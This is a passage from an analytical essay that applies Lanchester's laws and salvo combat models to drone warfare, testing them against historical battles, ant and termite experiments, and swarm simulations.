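These figures are national totals, so they are weak evidence of how many drones reached one defended place at one time, and they do not refute saturation. They show, however, that the limit of 80 cannot be treated as fixed. Defenders add guns and interceptors when raids grow, and faster drones can lower the limit even if raids do not grow.

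### Firing first

Suppose that each launcher fires three weapons, can intercept one, and is disabled by one hit. If seven launchers fire first at ten, the ten intercept 10 of the 21 weapons. The other 11 hit, which is enough to disable all ten, and the seven lose nothing. If the ten fire first, their 30 weapons easily destroy the seven. If both sides fire at the same moment, neither survives. Under the square law, ten would beat seven equal opponents with about seven left, but here the outcome depends on the timing.

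In general, an unanswered salvo destroys the whole enemy force when aG is at least (d + s)R. With these values, the attacker needs two-thirds of the defender's numbers. If the attacker could reload, five launchers would still lose, but even six would win, because they would leave only two opponents and could intercept those opponents' six weapons.

Striking first requires knowing where the enemy is, so Hughes multiplies offensive power by a factor for scouting and defensive power by one for alertness. If the seven launchers can aim only two-thirds of their weapons accurately, 14 weapons arrive and four hit. The six surviving launchers then destroy all seven. If the attackers catch the ten with half their defences unready, five launchers are enough to destroy all ten. Command and control has no separate term in the model because it affects nearly all the others, including how many units take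 part.

The result also assumes perfect allocation of targets. If the 11 hits land on the ten launchers at random, about three launchers survive on average. In the 275 simulated battles Cares ran to test the equations, ships likewise attacked the same targets twice and hits fell unevenly. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* gives the equations random inputs and finds that the average number of survivors can be a very misleading guide to the likely outcome.

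Battles between aircraft carriers were an early version of this problem. Hughes considers three carriers against two, where each carrier's aircraft can disable one enemy carrier. If the three attack first, they win without loss. If the two attack first, they leave one opponent, which can no longer win. If both sides strike at the same time, the larger side wins but loses two carriers, compared with about three-quarters of one under continuous fire. Armstrong (2014), in *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire*, estimates that attacking first at the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942 would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier.

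An unanswered salvo would also reverse the result of the contest between 300 excellent aircraft and 950 mediocre ones. Suppose each excellent aircraft disables 0.9 opponents per salvo and each mediocre one disables 0.1, with no interception and enough weapons for several rounds. If both sides always fire together, the 950 win with about 229 left. If the 300 fire one unanswered salvo first, they win with about 168 left.

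### When more is not better

How much a first strike matters depends on the balance between offence and defence. *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models* (Armstrong, 2003) divides salvo combat into three levels of lethality. Between identical units, lethality is low if one unit can stop every weapon another can fire in a salvo, high if a single salvo can disable a unit, and moderate in between. The launchers above fire three weapons against a combined defensive and staying power of two, so their lethality is high.

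His main example sets six strong ships against a varying number of weaker ones. A strong ship stops eight missiles and takes four hits to disable, while a weaker ship stops four and takes two hits. Only the number of missiles they fire changes:

| Missiles per salvo (strong ship, weaker ship) | What happens as the number of weaker ships grows |
| --- | --- |
| 4 and 2 (low lethality) | Up to 5, they all perish; from 6 to 24, neither side loses a ship; from 25, they win without loss |
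| 10 and 5 (moderate) | Below 12, they lose; at 12, both sides perish; above 12, they win, without loss from 15 |
| 18 and 9 (high) | Up to 7, they all perish; from 8 to 18, both sides perish; from 19, they win, without loss from 27 |

Each added ship reliably improves the result only at moderate lethality. At low lethality, increasing a force from six ships to 24 could gain nothing. At high lethality, increasing it from eight ships to 18 only results in ten more losses.

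High lethality can let the weaker side win a campaign. In Armstrong's example, one side has 21 ships and the other has 19 inferior ones. The weaker side arranges three battles, each with six of its ships against seven. Every battle destroys both forces, so the weaker side finishes with one ship and its opponent with none. This result depends on the stronger side accepting all three battles and keeping no reserve.

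Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, calls conditions unstable when the side with the greater combat potential no longer wins consistently. Instability grows as combat power increases relative to the ability to survive, and he suspects that weak staying power is usually the root cause. Small drones have almost no staying power because one hit destroys them. Forces of armed drones are therefore likely to fight under unstable conditions unless they can intercept or evade incoming fire.

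### The one-for-one trade

The calculations so far count launchers, which can fire again if they survive. A one-way drone can attack only once, however long it survives, so the square law's bonus for numbers disappears. If a force has N one-way drones, and each attacks one target and destroys it with probability p, they destroy at most pN targets on average. Doubling either N or p doubles that limit, so numbers and quality count equally.

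Better coordination can bring the average number of targets destroyed closer to pN, but not above it. Suppose 100 drones, each with a 50 percent chance of success, attack 50 targets, so pN is 50. They destroy about 32 if they choose targets at random, 37 or 38 if they divide evenly, two to a target, and about 48 if each waits to see whether the previous attack worked.

The linear law favoured the 300 excellent aircraft over the 950, but the one-for-one trade limits how much quality can help one-way drones, because a drone's probability of success, p, cannot exceed one. If 950 mediocre drones each succeed 40 percent of the time, they destroy 380 targets, while 300 perfect drones destroy 300. A ninefold advantage in quality is possible only if the mediocre drones succeed less than about one time in nine. A weapon that destroys several targets at once avoids this limit, but one that works against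 dispersed drones may be hard to build.

### When the square law returns

Hughes seems at first to contradict this. He finds numerical superiority the most consistently useful attribute, and calculates that a force with twice as many ships equals an opponent whose ships each have twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power. By the same rule, the 300 aircraft would have to be about 3.2 times as good as the 950 in all three respects. This is a square-law exchange, because doubling numbers offsets doubling both firepower and survivability.

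The two results are compatible because Hughes counts ships as units and missiles as the shots they fire. Ten launchers with three drones each carry 30 drones, as do five launchers with six each. But if each launcher can intercept one incoming weapon and is disabled by one hit, an enemy needs 20 accurate weapons to disable the ten launchers and only ten to disable the five. Adding drones to each launcher increases only firepower, while adding launchers also increases protection.

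Reusable shooters therefore restore the square law's bonus. *The salvo combat model with area fire* (Armstrong, 2013) confirms this for aimed salvos. If the shooters know only roughly where the enemy is and have to fire into an area, the result is again approximately linear. The bonus also requires shooters to survive long enough to fire again. Hughes estimates that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could disable about one enemy carrier. An exchange of strikes at that level gives the larger side only the linear-law result, which corresponds to the row with 500 survivors in the table based on Fiske's calculation.

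A robotic aircraft that fires missiles and returns to base could fall anywhere in that table, depending on how many opponents it can disable at once. A truck that launches one-way drones also counts as a reusable unit if the enemy can find and hit it. When both sides send their drones only against cities and power stations, neither reduces the other's launchers, so a larger arsenal does more damage but the square law does not apply.

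### A swarm crossing a layered defence

Hughes's equations leave out distance. Randow, Allaire and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, put it back. The four mathematicians, who work at the US Military Academy at West Point, model a swarm flying along a line towards a target. A fixed defence stands on the route, and a second group of drones flies out to meet the swarm, then turns and pursues it. Partial differential equations track how the density of each group changes over both space and time. For the attackers, with density f at position x:

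∂f/∂t + ∂(uf)/∂x = ε ∂²f/∂x² − losses

The term with the velocity u moves the swarm forward, and the term with ε lets it spread out slightly. The attackers never shoot back, and their rate of loss at each point is proportional to their density there and to the number of defenders within range, with nearer defenders counting more.

The model varies the defenders' range and spread, how firepower is divided between fixed and mobile defences, where they intercept the swarm, and whether the defending drones survive their attacks. With reusable defenders of equal strength, about 55 percent of the swarm survives the fixed defence alone, about 10 percent survives the mobile defence alone, and under 6 percent survives both together. The mobile defence does better because it stays with the swarm, which soon leaves the fixed defence behind. In one comparison, a force with 80 percent of its firepower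 in pursuing drones destroys 95 percent of the attackers, and a purely fixed defence needs about seven times the range to do as well. This advantage depends on the model's assumption that the defenders can keep up, which real interceptors might not manage against jet-powered drones.

Spreading out the fixed defence hardly mattered, because it lengthened the engagement and weakened it in equal measure. Short-range pursuers did best at a moderate spread. In a tight group, they trailed behind the swarm and could not reach much of it.

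The one-for-one trade reappears when the defending drones are expendable and have unlimited range. If A is the number of attackers, D the number of interceptor drones and c the number of interceptors used up per attacker destroyed, the equations reduce to:

dA/dt = −kAD

dD/dt = −ckAD

Dividing one by the other gives dD/dA = c, which is the linear law. If each interceptor succeeds with probability p, then c = 1/p and D interceptors destroy pD attackers, which matches the simple count.

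With a fixed defence that never runs out, the number of interceptors used no longer rises in proportion to the number of attackers. With equal strengths and one interceptor used per kill, destroying 100 attackers takes about 43 of 100 interceptors, because the fixed defence destroys the other 57 attackers. By the same equations, destroying 200 attackers would take about 72 interceptors instead of 86. When ranges are limited, intercepting early gives the interceptors longer to work but uses them up, while intercepting later lets the fixed defence thin out the swarm first.

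The model handles large raids poorly. It makes losses proportional to the number of attackers, so a reusable defence destroys the same share of 1,000 drones as of 100 and never saturates. Only expendable interceptors can run out. Randow and colleagues present the results as illustrations and have not fitted the model to combat data. The model is more useful for studying how layers of defence work together than for estimating how large a raid they could stop.

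### Dispersal and concentration

Davis uses both families of equations to explain where a force should concentrate. At long range, where cheap sensors and drones can find and hit any large formation, he follows the salvo model and recommends dispersal. At the objective, he follows Lanchester and recommends that the force gather, but only after it has suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones. It must then scatter again, and he quotes a warning that an infantry company may succeed in its attack and be destroyed immediately afterwards.

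Dispersal can help the ten launchers. If they stay together, a first strike by seven destroys them all. If they split into two distant groups of five, the enemy may find only one group. The seven destroy that group with weapons to spare, but the hidden five then fire 15 weapons. The seven intercept 7 of these, and the remaining 8 destroy the whole attacking force. If the seven find both groups, however, dispersal gains nothing, because they need only 20 of their 21 weapons to destroy all ten launchers.

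*Distributed Maritime Operations*, by the retired US Navy captain Cowden, is less favourable to dispersal. It compares two fleets of six ships, in which each ship fires eight missiles, can stop six and takes 2.64 hits to disable. If both fleets stay together and fire at once, each loses about 4.5 ships. If one fleet splits in half and the enemy catches three ships alone, the enemy destroys all three and suffers no damage, because their 24 missiles cannot get past a defence that can stop 36. The divided fleet comes out ahead only if one half stays hidden and both halves fire together, in which case it loses three ships and disables about 4.5. Cowden credits this result to good scouting and concealment rather than dispersal. That seems too strict, because the hidden half could hardly have stayed hidden if it had been alongside the other.

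Most of the disagreement arises because his ships defend themselves much better than the launchers do. Suppose every launcher on both sides could intercept two weapons instead of one. If the ten launchers stayed together, they would stop 20 of the 21 weapons fired at them, lose one launcher and destroy all seven enemy launchers in reply. If they split in half, they would lose the five that the enemy found, and the other five would land only one hit. Hughes likewise concludes that dispersal becomes attractive when one unit can destroy several, while a strong defence makes it worth concentrating. Davis's rule is sound where drones overwhelm defences, as he believes they do now, but the balance of offence and defence matters more than distance from the objective.

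Dispersed launchers can also concentrate their attack if their drones reach the target together. Davis's choice between dispersal and concentration is therefore partly a problem of communication and timing. Jamming that delayed half of a 200-drone raid could split it into two raids of 100. A defence able to stop 80 drones per raid would then let through 40 in total instead of 120.

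## Records of past battles and experiments with ants

Whether the 300 excellent aircraft or the 950 mediocre ones win depends on the exponent applied to force size, which is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Since the 1950s, analysts have tried to estimate that exponent from records of real battles.

### Iwo Jima

The square law's greatest success came early. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied it to the American capture of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in 1945. The battle lasted 36 days. The Americans began with 54,000 troops and added 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth, while the 21,500 Japanese received no reinforcements. Engel wrote Lanchester's equations with an extra term for the arrivals:

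dM/dt = P(t) − AN

dN/dt = −BM

M is the number of American troops, N the number of Japanese, and P(t) the rate at which Americans joined the fight. In his best fit, each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, and each American put 0.0106 Japanese out of action. The Japanese were about five times as effective per head, presumably because they fought from bunkers and tunnels. By the square law, about 49,000 Americans present from the start would have fought the Japanese to a draw. The Americans sent 73,000 in all, enough to overcome their large disadvantage in quality.

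Engel judged the fit by eye. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, Stymfal (2022) repeated the work with modern computers and measured how much of the variation in American strength each law reproduced, where 1 is a perfect score. The square law scored 0.994, the linear law 0.903, and a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, 0.941. When Stymfal let the exponents vary freely, the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, which gives an exponent on numbers of 2.05. In *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, Samz (1972) had already found that corrected casualty data also fitted closely.

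These scores overstate how well all the laws fit. Every model received the reinforcements as an input, so each was bound to reproduce the two big jumps in American strength. There was also no daily count of Japanese troops, so the curve for their numbers came from the model being tested. Stymfal found that a fairly wide range of exponents scored above 0.99. When he calculated the Japanese kill rate separately for each day, it varied a great deal and tended to fall, although the square law assumes that it stays constant.

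### Three centuries of land battles

D. Willard looked for the exponent in land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, describes his 1962 survey and repeats part of it on later battles. Willard worked from the totals for each battle. If armies of m and n soldiers lose m′ and n′ of them, then approximately:

log(n′/m′) = log E + γ log(m/n)

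E stands for relative quality. Under the square law γ should be 1, because doubling m doubles the enemy's losses for each of one's own. Under the linear law γ should be 0, because the ratio of losses does not depend on numbers. Fain's text swaps these two values, but the equation implies the ones given here. The exponent on numbers is 1 + γ.

Willard's estimates of γ ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, with most around −0.5. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the larger army tended to have the worse loss ratio, and that troops became better at killing as their own side shrank. Willard concluded that his results did not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles.

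Fain hoped that shorter fights would fit better, since the two sides would be in contact for more of the time. She took 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of which lasted two or three days, and got a γ of −0.594. The ratio of forces explained only about 7 percent of the variation in the ratio of losses. It also did not predict the winner well in either set of battles. Fain then replaced headcounts with estimates of combat power that allowed for weapons, terrain, posture and sometimes morale and leadership. This raised γ to 0.466, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5, but the ratio of combat power still explained only 9 percent of the variation.

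Sorting the engagements by type of defence was more informative. When troops attacked a fortified position, their own losses seemed to follow the square law and the defenders' losses the linear law. Fain's explanation is that the defenders could see their targets, while the attackers knew only roughly where the defenders were. Defenders in fortified positions also killed at almost three times the attackers' rate. For attacks on prepared positions and hasty defences, the pattern was reversed. These results are tentative because the 60 engagements were split into four groups, but they suggest that the two sides' losses in the same battle can follow different laws. A drone force that stayed hidden while its opponent crossed open sky might have the same advantage as the fortified defenders.

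### The Ardennes and Kursk

Daily records from both sides of a battle are rare. *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) uses such records from the German offensive in the Ardennes, covering 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. Bracken combined each side's tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and soldiers into one weighted measure of strength, and found that something close to the linear law fitted best. The weighting mixes the quality of units with their number, which MacKay warns against.

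Fricker (1998) soon contradicted this result in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*. He used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In his preferred model, a side's losses depended mainly on its own size. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, improved the square law's fit by adding a tactical factor and a date on which that factor changes. Extra terms like these nearly always improve a fit, but they also make it a weaker test of the law.

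In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) searched systematically for the coefficients that best fitted the Ardennes and Kursk, the huge tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1943. They found that many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well. None of the square, linear and logarithmic laws fitted particularly well, and none did consistently better than the others. This explains how earlier researchers could reach incompatible conclusions about the Ardennes from much the same data.

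Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, report much better predictions for both Iwo Jima and Kursk using a method borrowed from physics. But their formula forecasts each side's strength from that side's own recent strength and does not include the enemy's numbers. In its simplest form, it assumes that a force will lose the same share of its troops tomorrow as today. This may well be a good way to forecast losses in a long battle, but it does not support the idea that enemy numbers cause those losses.

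Other tests also went against the square law. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a square law with constant coefficients. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so that a side's losses rise faster with its own numbers than with the enemy's. Even mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, which Major Ronald Johnson (1989) analysed, seemed to follow an exponential law instead.

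### The Battle of Britain

Lanchester had air combat in mind, so the Battle of Britain matters more here than any tank battle. *Lanchester Models and the Battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) compares the daily losses of the Royal Air Force and the Luftwaffe with the number of sorties each flew between mid-August and the end of October 1940. In the best fit, British losses were proportional to the number of German sorties raised to the power 1.2, and German losses were proportional to the same number raised to the power 0.9. Neither formula included the number of British sorties.

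The ratio of losses was therefore almost independent of the ratio of forces, as under the linear law. One plausible reason is that the size of a German raid determined how much fighting took place, since British fighters went up to meet it and many never made contact. Some British commanders wanted to assemble several squadrons into a "Big Wing" before attacking, and the square law seemed to justify the delay. Johnson and MacKay found no support for this in the data.

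The study covers one campaign between crewed aircraft armed with guns, and several other formulas fitted the data nearly as well. Still, it directly tested whether a force's strength in air combat grows with the square of its numbers, and it found no sign that it does.

The exponent makes a great difference to how good the 300 aircraft have to be:

| Battles | Exponent on numbers | How many times as lethal the 300 must be to tie with the 950 |
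| --- | --- | --- |
| Iwo Jima, free exponents | 2.05 | 10.6 |
| Battle of Britain | about 1 | about 3.2 |
| Hartley's range of battles | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Land battles, 1618–1905 | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Italy, 1943–44 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With a ninefold advantage, the 300 would win in every row except the first.

### Why the records are hard to read

The low exponents probably understate the value of numbers, because commanders choose when to fight and bring more troops when the task is hard. Suppose that two battles both obey the square law. In one, equal armies meet in the open and suffer equal losses. In the other, the attacker faces defenders who are five times as effective, as at Iwo Jima, and therefore brings three times as many troops. The defenders then lose three soldiers for every five attackers lost. An analyst who compared only the numbers and losses would calculate a γ of −0.46, close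 to Willard's typical value, and would conclude that the larger army does worse, even though the extra troops helped the attacker.

Another problem is that not all the forces present are engaged. According to MacKay, the Allies in the Ardennes had about 0.8 support troops for every fighting soldier, and the Germans had about 0.5. Two armies of 100,000 with these ratios would have about 56,000 and 67,000 fighting troops, and only some of those would be in contact with the enemy on a given day. The Me 262's lethality is uncertain for the same reason.

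Daily loss figures are often poor as well. Units in heavy combat have little time to count, and their reports may assign losses to the wrong day. MacKay suspects that the battles most like Lanchester's mêlée are the least likely to produce accurate daily records, while good records tend to describe a series of small, separate engagements. The failure to find a square law in such records is therefore weak evidence against a square law within each engagement, but stronger evidence against applying the law to a whole campaign, as people do when they compare two countries' total stocks of drones.

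### How forces fight

Fain thought tactics explained much of what numbers did not. She mentions an earlier study of Korean War battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 percent when the simulated units followed the real units' tactics. However, the study's method forced a fit at the beginning and end of each battle.

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle made this into a general theory in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He argues that since the First World War, firepower has been so lethal that armies survive only by using what he calls the modern system. Under this system, troops disperse, use cover, move in small groups while others suppress the enemy with fire, and defend in depth with reserves behind them. He argues that doing this well limits an army's losses even against newer weapons, and that an army that does it badly loses heavily whatever its size. One of his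 cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces with far more tanks and massive air support failed to break through a deep German defence. Another is the 1991 Gulf War, where he attributes the very low American losses to advanced technology combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions.

Critics of Biddle's work on the Gulf War, including the airpower analyst Thomas Keaney, replied that it gave too little weight to the weeks of bombing before the ground attack. Skill in using forces is also hard to measure separately from success, since a defence that held tends to look well organised in hindsight. More importantly for drone combat, Biddle's theory concerns land warfare, where troops can hide behind hills and buildings. Aircraft at altitude have no such cover, so numbers and technology might matter more for them.

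In Lanchester's terms, good tactics such as taking cover can change both the kill rates and the exponent. For autonomous drones, much of this skill would be in the software, so a force could copy its best tactics to every machine, whereas an army has to train each soldier.

### Ants as fighters without commanders

Ants fight in large groups without commanders, each responding to its surroundings. Experimenters can also set the numbers on each side, so the results don't depend on a general's decision to accept battle. Ant fights are therefore the closest available substitute for a test of combat between autonomous agents.

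Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed in 1993 that Lanchester's laws apply to ants. Army ants, which attack in huge numbers, would benefit from the square law in the open, while a few strong fighters would do better in a series of duels. Biologists soon used the idea to explain why invasive ants tend to be small and why leafcutter ants send small workers to territorial battles. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, knew of no study that had checked the laws against casualties in animal fights.

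They also expected numbers to matter less in fights between animals than under the square law. Strong jaws help an ant both kill and survive, whereas a rifle does not block bullets. Only a limited number of ants can reach one opponent at once. In one of their models, a group's kill rate rises with its numerical advantage but levels off, reaching half its maximum when the group outnumbers its opponents three to one. By that formula, 300 fighters would tie with 950 if each were 5.4 times as lethal. The square law would require them to be ten times as lethal.

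Wills and Suarez (2013), in *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, staged fights between fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some made up of many small workers and others of fewer large ones. This resembles comparing two air forces with equal budgets. The large ants suffered heavier losses in open arenas, where small ants attacked them from several sides at once, than in tunnels. Losses among the small ants did not differ significantly between the two settings. In the wild, the researchers found more large workers foraging below ground than above it.

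Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, varied the numbers more finely. They set *Lasius paralienus*, which is stronger in single combat, against the invasive *Lasius neglectus*, whose workers often gang up two or three to one. Each row below is the average of five fights:

| Starting numbers (stronger, weaker) | Survivors after five hours (stronger, weaker) | Weaker ants lost per stronger ant lost |
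| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 7.6 and 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 and 10 | 4.2 and 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 and 11 | 1.2 and 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 and 12 | 2.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 13 | 1.8 and 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 14 | 2.2 and 10.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 and 15 | 1.4 and 12.6 | 0.7 |

Under the square law, the even fight implies that a stronger ant is about twice as good as a weaker one, so five stronger ants should tie with about seven weaker ones. Under the linear law, a stronger ant is 2.7 times as good, so five should tie with about 13. The weaker species clearly came out ahead only when it had 14 ants, which favours the linear law. But the linear law predicts a constant ratio of losses, and the ratio fell from 3.0 to 0.7 when the weaker side gained two ants. Neither law fits the whole table, though with so few fights, chance could explain some of the jumps in the ratio.

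Experiments with termites had similar results. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) staged 27 battles between colonies of one species, with 40 workers against 10, 25 against 25, or 10 against 40. The larger side had an advantage, though a smaller one than the square law predicts. Videos showed that the mechanism also differed from Lanchester's. Each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were near, which helped the larger group. This suggests that part of the benefit of numbers in drone combat may depend on whether the drones cooperate.

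### Complex ground

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested how the battlefield affects the value of numbers. They first pitted strong infantry, Teutonic Knights, against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen in the computer strategy game Age of Empires II. A single Knight lost to five or more Swordsmen, according to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*. On open ground, a small army of Knights could defeat up to 50 Swordsmen. When barriers of water funnelled the attackers, nine Knights could defeat up to 70.

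If the open battle followed the square law, this change in terrain had the same effect as doubling the quality of every Knight, because (70/50)² is about 2. Alternatively, one can hold quality fixed and treat the terrain as lowering the exponent from 2 to about 1.7. In the contest between 300 and 950 aircraft, the 300 win if the exponent is below 1.91, so a drop of this size would be more than enough for them to win.

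A game's programmers decide how its soldiers fight, so the researchers repeated the test with live ants. They put 20 Australian meat ants, which always beat the much smaller Argentine ants in duels, against up to 200 Argentine ants. Some battles were in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, though this does not show that the strips changed which side won. Lymbery and colleagues suggest in *Ant warfare*, their own account of the work, that the finding helps explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed land, where people have cleared away the debris that breaks up the ground.

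### From soldiers and ants to drones

Most armies retreat or surrender long before they are destroyed, which is one reason their battles fit Lanchester's equations badly. Fear does not make drones retreat or surrender, so in this respect a battle between them might look more like Iwo Jima, where the Japanese could not withdraw and nearly all fought to the death, than like the Ardennes. Drones of one model are also nearly identical, as the equations assume. But they share the same faults, so an enemy who learned to jam or deceive one could do the same to all of them at once, and kill rates could change abruptly in the middle of a battle.

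Ants have to touch their enemies, and only a few can fit around one opponent. Aircraft with missiles can concentrate their fire on a target from many kilometres away, so crowding should limit them less, and numbers probably matter more for them than the ant experiments suggest. Small drones that ram each other are more like ants because they also have to make contact.

The terrain finding should apply best to drones flying low among trees and buildings, where only a few can approach a target at a time. At high altitude nothing blocks the way, but short sensor range or jamming could similarly keep part of the larger force out of the fight.

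Some ant species also mix fighters that take few resources to raise with fighters that take many. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* describes colonies in which the smallest workers take the losses at the front and so protect much scarcer nestmates, some of which weigh 500 times as much. MacKay's formula for mixed forces implies that an air force with a few excellent aircraft should protect them in the same way.

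The ants could not choose where they fought or how many opponents they faced, because the experimenters put them in the dish. People will still decide when to launch autonomous drones, so a commander with 300 aircraft could decline an open fight against 950.

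## Computer simulations of swarm against swarm

In the ant experiments, researchers could choose how many fighters each side had, but not how a fighter moved or picked its opponent. In a computer simulation, they can choose all three and repeat the battle thousands of times.

### How a simulated battle works

An agent-based simulation tracks every drone separately, whereas Lanchester's equations track only the total number of units on each side. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses such a simulation to study one swarm attacking a base defended by another.

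The simulation advances in very short steps, each of which begins by calculating where every drone goes. Attackers head for the base, and defenders head for the centre of the attacking swarm. Drones on the same side move apart if they are less than two units from each other and move together if they are between two and three units apart, which keeps each swarm in a loose cluster. Attackers also steer away from any defender within six units, but defenders do not steer away from attackers. The distance units are arbitrary.

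Each drone then fires at the nearest enemy. Its kill rate is highest at point-blank range and falls smoothly with distance. At the drone's weapon range, the rate is 32 percent of the maximum, at twice that distance 5 percent, and at three times 0.3 percent. Multiplying the rate by the length of the step gives the chance of a kill. The computer draws a random number for each drone to decide whether it survives, removes those destroyed, and starts the next step. Because luck affects every battle, Clark and colleagues averaged five battles with different starting positions for each combination of settings.

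If every drone stayed at the same distance from its target, each survivor would kill at a constant rate, and the simulation would on average follow the square law. Any departure from it must therefore come from how the swarms move and how long they stay in range.

### One curve for many battles

Clark and colleagues simulated 50, 75 or 100 attackers against 30 to 400 defenders, and varied the rate of fire and weapon range on both sides. For each of the 5,040 combinations, they measured the share of attackers that survived. This share fell from nearly all to almost none as the number of defenders increased, but the number at which it dropped varied greatly with the weapons.

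The results fall close to a single curve once the number of defenders, N_d, is divided by an "effective" number of attackers, N_eff:

share of attackers surviving = ½[1 − tanh(log(N_d/N_eff))]

Half the attackers survive when N_d equals N_eff. The effective number depends on the actual number of attackers, N_a, and on the two sides' rates of fire, λ_a for the attackers and λ_d for the defenders:

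N_eff ≈ A × N_a × (λ_a/λ_d)^0.6

Attackers that fire twice as fast therefore count as about 1.5 times as many. The factor A depends on the weapon ranges, R_a and R_d. As long as the defenders' range is at least about 0.6 times the attackers', it is:

A ≈ 5e^(−1.8 R_d/R_a)

Clark and colleagues give the example of a planner who faces 50 attackers with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6, but they do not work it out. One available defender fires twice as fast as the attackers but has a range of only 4, which gives an N_eff of 50 × 1.51 × 0.66, or about 50. The other has the same rate of fire and range as the attackers, which gives about 41. They estimate that a successful defence needs about twice N_eff, so the planner would need 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones. The longer-ranged drone is the better purchase if it costs less than about 20 percent more than the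 fast-firing one.

The factor of two is only a rough guide. On the fitted curve, a defence of that size would still leave a fifth of the attackers alive, or ten of the 50. Either the simulated results fall faster than the curve, or some attackers would get through, and the researchers count the defence as a failure if even one attacker reaches the base.

### Between the square law and the linear law

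The power of 0.6 shows how well a higher rate of fire can make up for smaller numbers. Under the square law the corresponding power is 0.5, because doubling a force's numbers offsets a fourfold advantage in quality. Under the linear law it is 1. Taking the reciprocal gives the exponent on numbers used in earlier sections:

| | Square law | Clark and colleagues | Linear law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
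| Power of the rate-of-fire ratio | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exponent on numbers | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Fewer defenders needed if they fire twice as fast | 29% | 34% | 50% |
| Lethality the 300 aircraft need to tie with the 950 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

The simulated battles are much closer to the square law, so numbers still matter more than rate of fire, but they depart from it enough to change the result of RAND's example. With an exponent of 1.7 and a ninefold advantage, the 300 excellent aircraft beat the 950 mediocre ones and have about 128 left. At equal cost, they would face 1,410 robotic aircraft and lose, because they would need to be about 13 times as lethal to match them. Clark and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.6, and it applies only to rate of fire. Range had a stronger effect in their example, where raising the defenders' range from 4 to 6 cuts the number needed by 45 percent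 and doubling their rate of fire cuts it by 34 percent.

An older simulation came out close to the linear law. Lauren (2005), in *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the MANA Cellular Automaton Combat*, used MANA, a program from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency in which fighters move around a grid of squares. Each fighter headed for a flag on the far side of the map and avoided other fighters, enemies four times as strongly as friends. In every step, it had a 1 percent chance of killing an enemy within range. A force of 100 met smaller forces with identical weapons:

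| Size of smaller force | Its losses per enemy lost, square law | Its losses per enemy lost, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The larger force's numbers did not improve its loss-exchange ratio. It would still win a fight to the finish against the 30, but with 70 fighters left instead of 95. Lauren attributes this to how the forces spread out. They met in two lines, which soon broke up into scattered clusters, so much of the larger force was probably out of range at any moment. His own formula, which measures how dispersed each side is, erred in the opposite direction, predicting that the 30 would lose only about one fighter for every three they killed. In his other scenarios, Lanchester's equations tended to work best when the fighters stayed in a single clump or when one side had a higher kill rate.

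The results may differ mainly because Clark's drones pull together while Lauren's fighters push apart. If so, neither simulation can establish which law would apply to real drones, because that would depend on whether their software keeps them together and whether the enemy lets them stay together.

Das, Sati and Gupta, in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, use an equation that covers both laws. Their article models tanks and infantry, not drones, and its newest reference dates from 2006. If n shooters face m targets, and p is the chance that a given target is visible and a shooter has found it, the targets' rate of loss is:

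a × n × [1 − (1 − p)^m]

The bracketed term is the chance that a shooter has at least one target available, and a is its kill rate when it has one. The term is close to 1 when targets are easy to find, so the square law holds. When targets are very hard to find, it is close to pm, so the loss rate depends on the numbers on both sides, as in the linear law.

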